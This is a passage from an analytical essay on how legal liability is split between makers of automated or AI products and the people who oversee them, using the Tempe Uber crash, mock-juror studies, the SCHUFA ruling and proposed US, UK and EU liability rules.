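Green also gives an example of blame moving down an organization. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, with the chief citing "a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose such a system were more responsible for the arrest than the people who used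 it.

The claim about incentives comes mainly from *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023). The paper argues that if liability falls on whoever is present, companies have a reason to keep someone present, "even if that human has no effective means" of changing the outcome. For instance, a developer of diagnostic software can reduce its own risk of liability by leaving the final diagnosis to a doctor. IDx-DR, one of the few products that diagnose patients without a doctor, comes with malpractice insurance for that reason. These examples show that companies pay attention to who will be liable, but not that they build less safe products when someone else is liable.

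### The Uber crash in Tempe

The case critics cite most often is more mixed than they suggest. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking because that system's radar could interfere with Uber's. Uber's software would brake hard in an emergency only if braking could still prevent the crash. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided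 the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Uber had also weakened its oversight about five months earlier by cutting the number of operators in each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Even so, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban in less than a year.

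The board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. *US safety board chair criticizes Uber for 2018 fatal self-driving crash* quotes the board's chairman calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions".

In March 2019, prosecutors announced that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death, but in 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

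In criminal law, then, the nearest person did take the blame, though she may have been able to do her job. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, with a clear view and a working brake pedal. Nanda Min Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* treats her streaming as an example of what happens when people monitor a reliable machine, and the NTSB likewise called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But she streamed the show for the whole trip, which looks more like a decision than a lapse. A fair account would hold her responsible for that decision and Uber responsible for a system in which one person's decision could kill somebody.

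Blaming the driver did not relieve Uber of pressure either. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and the company kept its self-driving cars off public roads everywhere for nine months. When it resumed testing, still before anyone was charged, it put two people in each car, installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, was under less pressure to act. The board had urged it to require safety reports from companies that test self-driving cars. NHTSA promised to consider this, but added that all vehicles "require a fully attentive operator at all times", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). That was true, but it did not address what testing companies should have to prove.

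### How people divide the blame

Experiments give a better idea of whether Tempe was typical. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, a 2020 paper by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reports one. Participants read about a car, controlled jointly by a person and a machine, that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made errors, they blamed the machine less.

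This matters for supervised products because harm usually requires two errors, one by the product and one by the overseer who fails to correct it. By contrast, Peng Liu and Yong Du reported in 2022 that people judged a crash more harshly when automation had caused it than when a human driver had, and placed more blame on the automation and its creators. Each crash they compared had only one cause, so their result is compatible with Awad's.

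A 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how mock jurors judge radiologists who use AI. Participants read about a patient who suffered harm after a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and decided whether the radiologist had failed in their duty of care:

| What jurors heard about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
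| The AI found the bleed, but the radiologist did not | 72.9% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, so the AI's error gave the radiologist little if any protection. The researchers did not ask about the AI's maker, so the study cannot show whether jurors would have excused the maker. It does show that a radiologist takes a legal risk by rejecting a warning that turns out to be right.

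Real courts seem to lean the same way. Botero Arcila's *AI Liability in Europe* cites research finding that American courts tend to hold the human in the loop liable for accidents with automated systems. A European Commission expert group similarly found that national laws in Europe tend to assume that the person in front, such as the driver, is in full control. Both findings predate the *Benavides* verdict and the new directive.

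### Does shifting the blame make products less safe?

Shifting blame to the driver could weaken a maker's incentive to fit the $4 million driver monitor from the discussion of design defects. A maker that pays for all the harm saves $12 million in crash costs by fitting it. A maker that pays 33%, Tesla's share in *Benavides*, saves $3.96 million, slightly less than the monitor costs. If the driver takes all the blame, the maker saves nothing.

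The calculation leaves out punitive damages, recalls and lost sales, any of which could change the result. It also leaves out the drivers, who have to pay the rest. They or their insurers would pay more for a car with the monitor if they knew how much it reduced crashes, but few buyers are likely to know this.

There is little evidence that liability changes designs. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reviewed the few available studies, which covered small aircraft, cars and a vaccine. The studies did not find that liability had made these products significantly safer. Polinsky and Shavell think that regulation and the fear of losing customers already push makers of widely sold products to make them safe. If they are right, moving liability onto overseers reduces safety less than critics fear, because makers' liability was adding little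 to safety.

The history of supervised products fits that view. Uber changed its test cars after a suspension and a public investigation, and Tesla updated Autopilot in 2023 after pressure from a regulator. Neither change followed a verdict. But a company can also change a design because it expects to be sued, and it would rarely say so. It would be useful to compare similar products, some whose makers could pass liability to an overseer and some whose makers could not, but no such study of AI products seems to exist.

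### Four objections

A defender of oversight can argue that even a poor overseer reduces harm by catching some errors. Anthropic's testers rejected about 14% of dangerous commands. Green also cites a study of a child welfare agency near Pittsburgh, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

Whether the 14% is a real gain depends on what would have happened without the overseer. If the maker relies on the overseer and lets dangerous errors rise by more than about 16%, the gain disappears. The product may also be in use only because it has an overseer. Green argues that the promise of human review makes governments comfortable with algorithms they would otherwise reject. In Detroit, the right comparison may be with a police force without facial recognition. For a dosing program that hospitals would buy anyway, a doctor who catches one overdose in seven makes patients safer.

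The second objection, which has some experimental support, is that blame makes overseers more careful. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Removing all responsibility from overseers would therefore be a mistake.

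But holding overseers accountable doesn't give them information they lack. The operators at Three Mile Island were missing a gauge they needed, and fear of the consequences could not have made up for it. Blame can also make overseers careful about the wrong thing. A radiologist who knew about the mock-juror study would have good reason to follow the AI's warnings even when they seemed mistaken, and some healthy patients would then have needless tests.

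Sometimes the overseer is also the person who can most easily prevent the harm. The driver in Tempe only had to look up, and a programmer using a coding agent can keep the password for a live database away from it. Htin replies that an AI developer can build a feature once that makes its system easier to check, while every customer has to keep paying for oversight. Htin gives no figures, and how these costs compare will vary by product. In Tempe, both the driver and the developer could have taken simple precautions, and the law can hold both responsible for failing to do so.

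The last objection is that juries do hold makers liable, as in *Benavides*. A federal appeals court also revived the case against Cerner, refusing to let a doctor's oversight end the claim. These cases show that the overseer does not always take all the blame. They are weaker evidence that makers face enough pressure, since few cases reach a jury. Elish adds that people who blame themselves for an accident may never use their legal rights.

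The argument that nominal oversight shifts blame without reducing risk fits coding agents well, because the user's contract usually leaves the supplier with almost none of the loss, but it fits poorly when a car injures a cyclist in a country that applies the new directive. In cases between these, how well it fits depends largely on whether judges consider what the overseer could actually do.

### Looking past a formal human step

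The EU's Court of Justice did something similar in *SCHUFA*, its 2023 ruling on credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, arguing that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

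If the lender's decision were the only one, the EU's restriction on solely automated decisions would not apply to SCHUFA. The lender had never seen SCHUFA's formula and could not explain it, so the applicant might have had no way to get an explanation from anyone.

The court instead treated the score as the decision, provided the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. In effect, the judges gave more weight to what determined the outcome than to who formally made the decision.

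The ruling weakens one of the critics' complaints. Crootof and colleagues and Green both wrote before it, when some scholars thought a company could avoid the restriction by adding a person who did almost nothing. Official guidance already said that human involvement had to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", but unlike the judgment, guidance does not bind a court. The judgment still leaves open how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the restriction to apply.

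A judge in a product liability case could reason as the court did in *SCHUFA*, although that ruling is about data protection and does not make any software defective. Before counting a doctor's review in favor of a dosing program's maker, the judge could ask how often doctors had changed a dose, and whether the doses they changed were the wrong ones.

### Signs of nominal oversight

Philosophers and lawyers often discuss this under the name *meaningful human control*, which according to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) concerns how much influence a person should have over an action and how aware of it they must be. "Meaningful" is hard to test, and Green found that none of the policies calling for meaningful oversight defined it. Crootof and colleagues are more specific. They say that it may be fair to hold a person responsible who has the power, information, judgment and time to make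 the final decision. An outsider can check most of these from records:

| What to check | Suggests nominal oversight | Suggests effective oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Too short to read the file | Long enough to check the doubtful points |
| Override rate | Far below the product's known error rate | Close to the error rate, with mostly correct overrides |
| Information | Only the product's answer | The inputs, and evidence from elsewhere |
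| Authority | Overrides need permission or count against the overseer | The overseer can stop or change the action alone |

The time reviewers spend is often the easiest part of oversight to measure. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months using a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up payment for routine tests, but nobody can review a patient's file in that time.

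An override rate needs more care, but it does put a ceiling on the catch rate. An overseer cannot correct more errors than the number of outputs they change, so

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If a hiring tool is wrong about 5% of applicants and the recruiter changes 0.5% of its decisions, the recruiter catches at most 10% of the errors, or fewer if some of the changes were mistakes. Because changes can be mistakes, a high override rate does not prove that oversight works. Green cites studies of American judges who often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, typically with worse results.

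An inspector needs more than a count to check whether an overseer has the information to spot an AI product's errors and the authority to overrule it. To check information, the inspector could sit at the overseer's screen and try to spot a planted error using only what the screen shows. To check authority, the inspector could find out what happened to the last few people who overruled the product.

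These checks are useful only if somebody does them. The camera in Uber's test car recorded the driver looking down for nearly a third of her last trip, and investigators found no sign that anyone at the company had reviewed videos of her earlier trips.

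## Proposed rules for dividing liability between makers and overseers

Lawmakers and scholars have proposed rules that would settle in advance who pays when an overseer misses an error. The rules differ in how they would treat the three incidents described at the start, in which an inattentive driver's car hit a cyclist, a busy doctor accepted an overdose, and a developer approved the deletion of customer records.

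### Protecting the maker

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would make AI developers immune from civil liability for errors their products make while a "learned professional" uses them to serve a client. The professional must hold a license, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment.

In return for immunity, the developer must publish two documents before releasing the product. One describes the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The other gives the instructions that shape its behavior. The developer must also tell professionals about known failure modes, and must update these disclosures within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new failure mode. The immunity does not cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

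Lummis argues that predictable rules encourage safer development and that professionals should remain responsible for their advice. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office says professionals must "verify the system's outputs, and stand behind the advice they deliver".

But the bill requires developers to disclose flaws, not to fix them. The dosing program's maker could state that the program assumes every weight is in kilograms and owe the patient nothing, even if adding a check on the unit would cost almost nothing. A court might call it reckless to leave such a flaw in place, but recklessness is harder to prove than a defect. The patient would be left with a malpractice claim, which fails if the doctor acted reasonably.

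The bill would not affect the cyclist, because the driver is not a professional serving a client. Most programmers have no professional license, so the bill would rarely protect the supplier of a coding agent.

Florida's bill would have protected carmakers. Senator Tom Leek filed it in January 2026, five months after the *Benavides* verdict, to provide "reasonable certainty in the allocation of liability". The Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026) covered driving systems from Level 2 upward. A claimant suing over a system's design, warnings or performance would have had to prove one of four things by clear and convincing evidence:

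- A known manufacturing defect in the system's hardware caused the harm.
- The system broke a federal safety standard for such systems.
- The system was operating outside the conditions it was designed for. This ground did not apply to Levels 1 and 2.
- The maker committed fraud or deliberately hid a known, dangerous defect.

The cyclist could realistically use only the last of these. The car's hardware worked, and the third ground excludes supervised cars. Federal standards offer little help because, as the engineer Philip Koopman told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), they do not cover how safely a computer drives. A maker that discloses in its manual that the car can miss stop signs has hardly hidden the problem. The bill would therefore have provided certainty mainly by making the driver pay, and a cyclist hit by a driver with little money or insurance would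 have borne most of the loss.

The bill also contradicted itself, because one subsection restricted breach-of-warranty claims and another said it did not limit them. It died in the Judiciary Committee on 13 March. Electrek notes that Leek can refile it and that a lobbying firm in the state capital recently began working for Tesla on liability for driver assistance.

### Deciding who was driving

Another approach makes responsibility depend on whether the person or the computer was driving. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the "user-in-charge", a person who sits at the controls of an authorised self-driving car while the system drives. That person commits no offence through the way the car drives, but can still commit one by being drunk at the controls.

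If the car signals the person to take over, the protection lasts until a set transition period ends. It also covers an offence that results from something the car did before the handover, provided the person then drives as a careful and competent driver would. The occupant therefore would not face prosecution merely because the car handed over control half a second before a crash. People lose the protection if they tamper with the car so that the system works where it is not authorised.

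These provisions concern criminal offences, and Parliament left ministers to bring them into force later. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. The insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*, a law firm's guide, warns that much about liability still depends on future regulations.

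It is fair to protect people from prosecution for not watching the road when the law has told them they need not watch it. This protection applies only if the car can travel "autonomously", and the Act requires it to do so safely and legally. A car that needs constant supervision does not qualify, however much of the driving it does, so a driver who glances at a shop window in one is not protected.

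Such a boundary can tempt makers to keep calling their cars supervised. Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* describes a similar "Level 2 Loophole" in American state laws, which regulate automated cars but exempt any car whose maker says a person is supervising it.

Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed a rule for supervised cars too. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024) proposes that the law treat the software as a "computer driver" and hold the maker liable for negligence if the software drives less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired person would. The cyclist would not have to find a flaw in the software or propose a better design, because a careful driver stops at stop signs. Koopman's *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) argues that this would disrupt the legal system less than turning everyday crashes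 into product liability cases.

Widen and Koopman also limit how far the maker can blame the driver. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023) sets out separate rules for testing, autonomous, supervised and conventional driving. In AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*, Koopman explains that the computer has the duty of care while it steers. The duty can return to the driver if the driver ignores the monitor's warnings or the computer signals a handover, but only after ten seconds. In supervised driving, the maker must also provide effective monitoring, and drivers must step in when they could reasonably be expected to know they should.

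At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 134 metres in ten seconds. The monitor gave no warning to the driver who glanced at the shop window, so the maker would pay the cyclist. The driver would share the blame only if a jury thought it should have been obvious that the car was not going to stop. Koopman doubts that it would be, since a driver whose car has stopped at 999 signs in a row learns not to prepare to brake at the thousandth. If the driver had ignored an alarm for the 12 seconds before the crash, the duty would have returned to the driver after ten seconds, two seconds before the crash.

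A maker could exploit this rule by sounding alarms early and often. The IIHS study of Tesla drivers suggests that people soon learn to do just enough to silence frequent warnings. A court could refuse to treat such a monitor as effective, but it would then need the kind of expert evidence that the proposal is supposed to make unnecessary.

New legislation may not be necessary. Robertson argues in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* that existing product liability law already allows courts to hold carmakers primarily liable, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's fault, because their marketing encourages drivers to trust the system. *Benavides* partly supports this argument, but the jury put most of the fault on the driver.

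### Making the maker answer first

The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*), which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. A developer would be strictly liable for a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous when people use it or foreseeably misuse it. Claimants would usually have to show a reasonable alternative design, though a court could infer a defect when the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

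The bill would protect most *deployers*, the people or organizations that use or operate a system, from liability. A deployer would still be liable if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it, or if the developer could not be made to pay. In Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin says lawsuits will "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind".

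The patient would have a good claim, because a check on the unit of weight is an obvious alternative design. The cyclist could point to the $40 driver monitor as an alternative design. The bill could make the most difference to the company that lost its database, because it bans contract terms that unreasonably limit the developer's liability, perhaps including caps of one year's fees. A company could probably sue, because the bill refers to harm to businesses as well as consumers, and carelessly approving a command is not intentional misuse.

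The bill is unclear about shared fault. If a hospital modified the dosing program and both it and the developer contributed to an overdose, the bill makes them "jointly and severally" liable, which normally means each owes the whole sum. But the bill applies this rule only to "the portion of harm" that each caused. With losses of $1 million and equal fault, the patient might collect $1 million from either, or only $500,000. The bill also does not specify how a driver's or doctor's carelessness affects what the developer owes, so state law would probably still decide that.

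Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* raises another objection, that the bill would allow new lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law, which may be unfair to developers.

Neither federal bill has advanced far. In June 2026, PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* listed Lummis's bill as still in committee, and in August, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* listed the other as only introduced. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

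The law professor Charlotte Tschider would go further than Durbin and Hawley. Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that the people who design, train and test an AI system should be responsible for its safety, because its users have much less information and cannot reliably judge its output. Makers also have less reason to keep testing their products if they can pass liability to users.

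Tschider proposes a federal statute that would let a maker count on an overseer when assessing its product's risks only if it showed that it had thoroughly designed the product for human oversight. Such design would include giving the person and the computer different tasks, and checking that the interface lets people spot dangerous malfunctions and avoid harm. The maker would have to keep its design documents, including those for rejected designs, for at least ten years, which would help claimants propose an alternative design.

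In effect, Tschider starts with the output test but lets the maker qualify for the actual-overseer test. Individual users would be liable only for reckless or intentional conduct, so the driver's glance and the doctor's haste would not normally make them liable. A hospital would have to assess the program before using it and would be responsible for the risks it accepted, or for all the program's risks if it made no assessment.

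For driver assistance, nearly everything would depend on the exception. No supervised car is safe without a driver, so every maker would have to prove that it had designed for one, and Tschider leaves regulators to decide what proof is enough. The proposal would also remove a useful incentive, since the experiment by Skitka and colleagues suggests that accountability makes overseers more careful. The developer who approved the deletion would still have a reason to be careful, because the lost records belong to their own company, but a driver who is not liable for carelessness has less reason to protect a cyclist.

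### The dispute in the European Parliament

European Union lawmakers disagree about whether AI needs liability rules beyond those in the new directive. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for a new AI liability law, while the center-right wanted less regulation, as Stanciuc reported. The Socialists' Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake" to withdraw the earlier proposal. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

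*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen has likewise said the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Critics have a good objection when it comes to injured people, because the Act lets authorities fine companies but does not compensate victims. The split is not entirely along party lines, since Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, is among the members who see gaps in the law.

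Reviving the 2022 proposal would not help every victim. One of its recitals excluded harm caused by a person who had merely taken an AI system's advice into account, as the doctor who accepted the overdose did. A new law would have to drop that exclusion to make the patient's claim against the hospital easier.

### Who would pay

The table covers cases where the cyclist and the patient can prove any defect the rule requires them to prove, and where the maker met the RISE Act's disclosure duties.

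| Rule | Cyclist's injuries | Patient's overdose | Deleted customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Maker and driver, as now | Doctor | Mostly the customer, as now |
| Florida bill | Driver, unless the maker hid a known defect | Not covered | Not covered |
| UK Act | Driver or the driver's insurer, because the car is supervised | Not covered | Not covered |
| Widen and Koopman | Maker, and the driver if the need to brake was obvious | Not covered | Not covered |
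| AI LEAD Act | Maker, and the driver under state law | Maker, and the doctor under state law | Probably the supplier, if the agent was defective |
| Tschider | Maker | Maker, and the hospital for risks it accepted | Unclear, since contracts between companies might still limit the claim |
| New EU law (no draft yet) | Maker, as under the new directive | Maker, as under the new directive | Depends on whether the law covers business losses |

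### What each rule rewards

In the earlier example, a maker that considers only its own liability gains from fitting the $4 million driver monitor if it bears more than a third of the crash costs the monitor prevents. Under the Florida bill, the maker would have borne almost none of those costs, so it would have gained more from a manual that listed every known weakness.

The RISE Act also gives makers a reason to write longer documents. Some of these could be useful. A hospital that learned an AI product makes errors with weights in pounds could start recording every weight in kilograms. But a maker that lists 200 failure modes is protected from liability for all 200, even though a doctor with a minute to spare will not read the list.

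The AI LEAD Act mainly rewards safer design, especially where the fix is cheap and easy for a claimant to describe. It gives makers less reason to study the people who oversee their products, unless claimants propose better monitoring as the alternative design. Britain's law encourages makers to build cars that need no supervision, but it does little to improve cars that still need it.

Under Widen and Koopman's rule, makers can reduce their liability by making the car drive better or by fitting a monitor good enough to return the duty of care to the driver. Tschider's rule rewards better oversight in hospitals and offices as well as cars, because a maker gets credit for a human check only if it has designed the product to make that check work.

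Congress could add a similar incentive to the RISE Act by requiring developers to test and publish what share of a program's errors ordinary doctors catch on a normal shift, and granting immunity only if that share is above a set level. If doctors caught only 20% of the wrong doses and the required level was higher, the developer would have to improve the program or remain liable for its errors.
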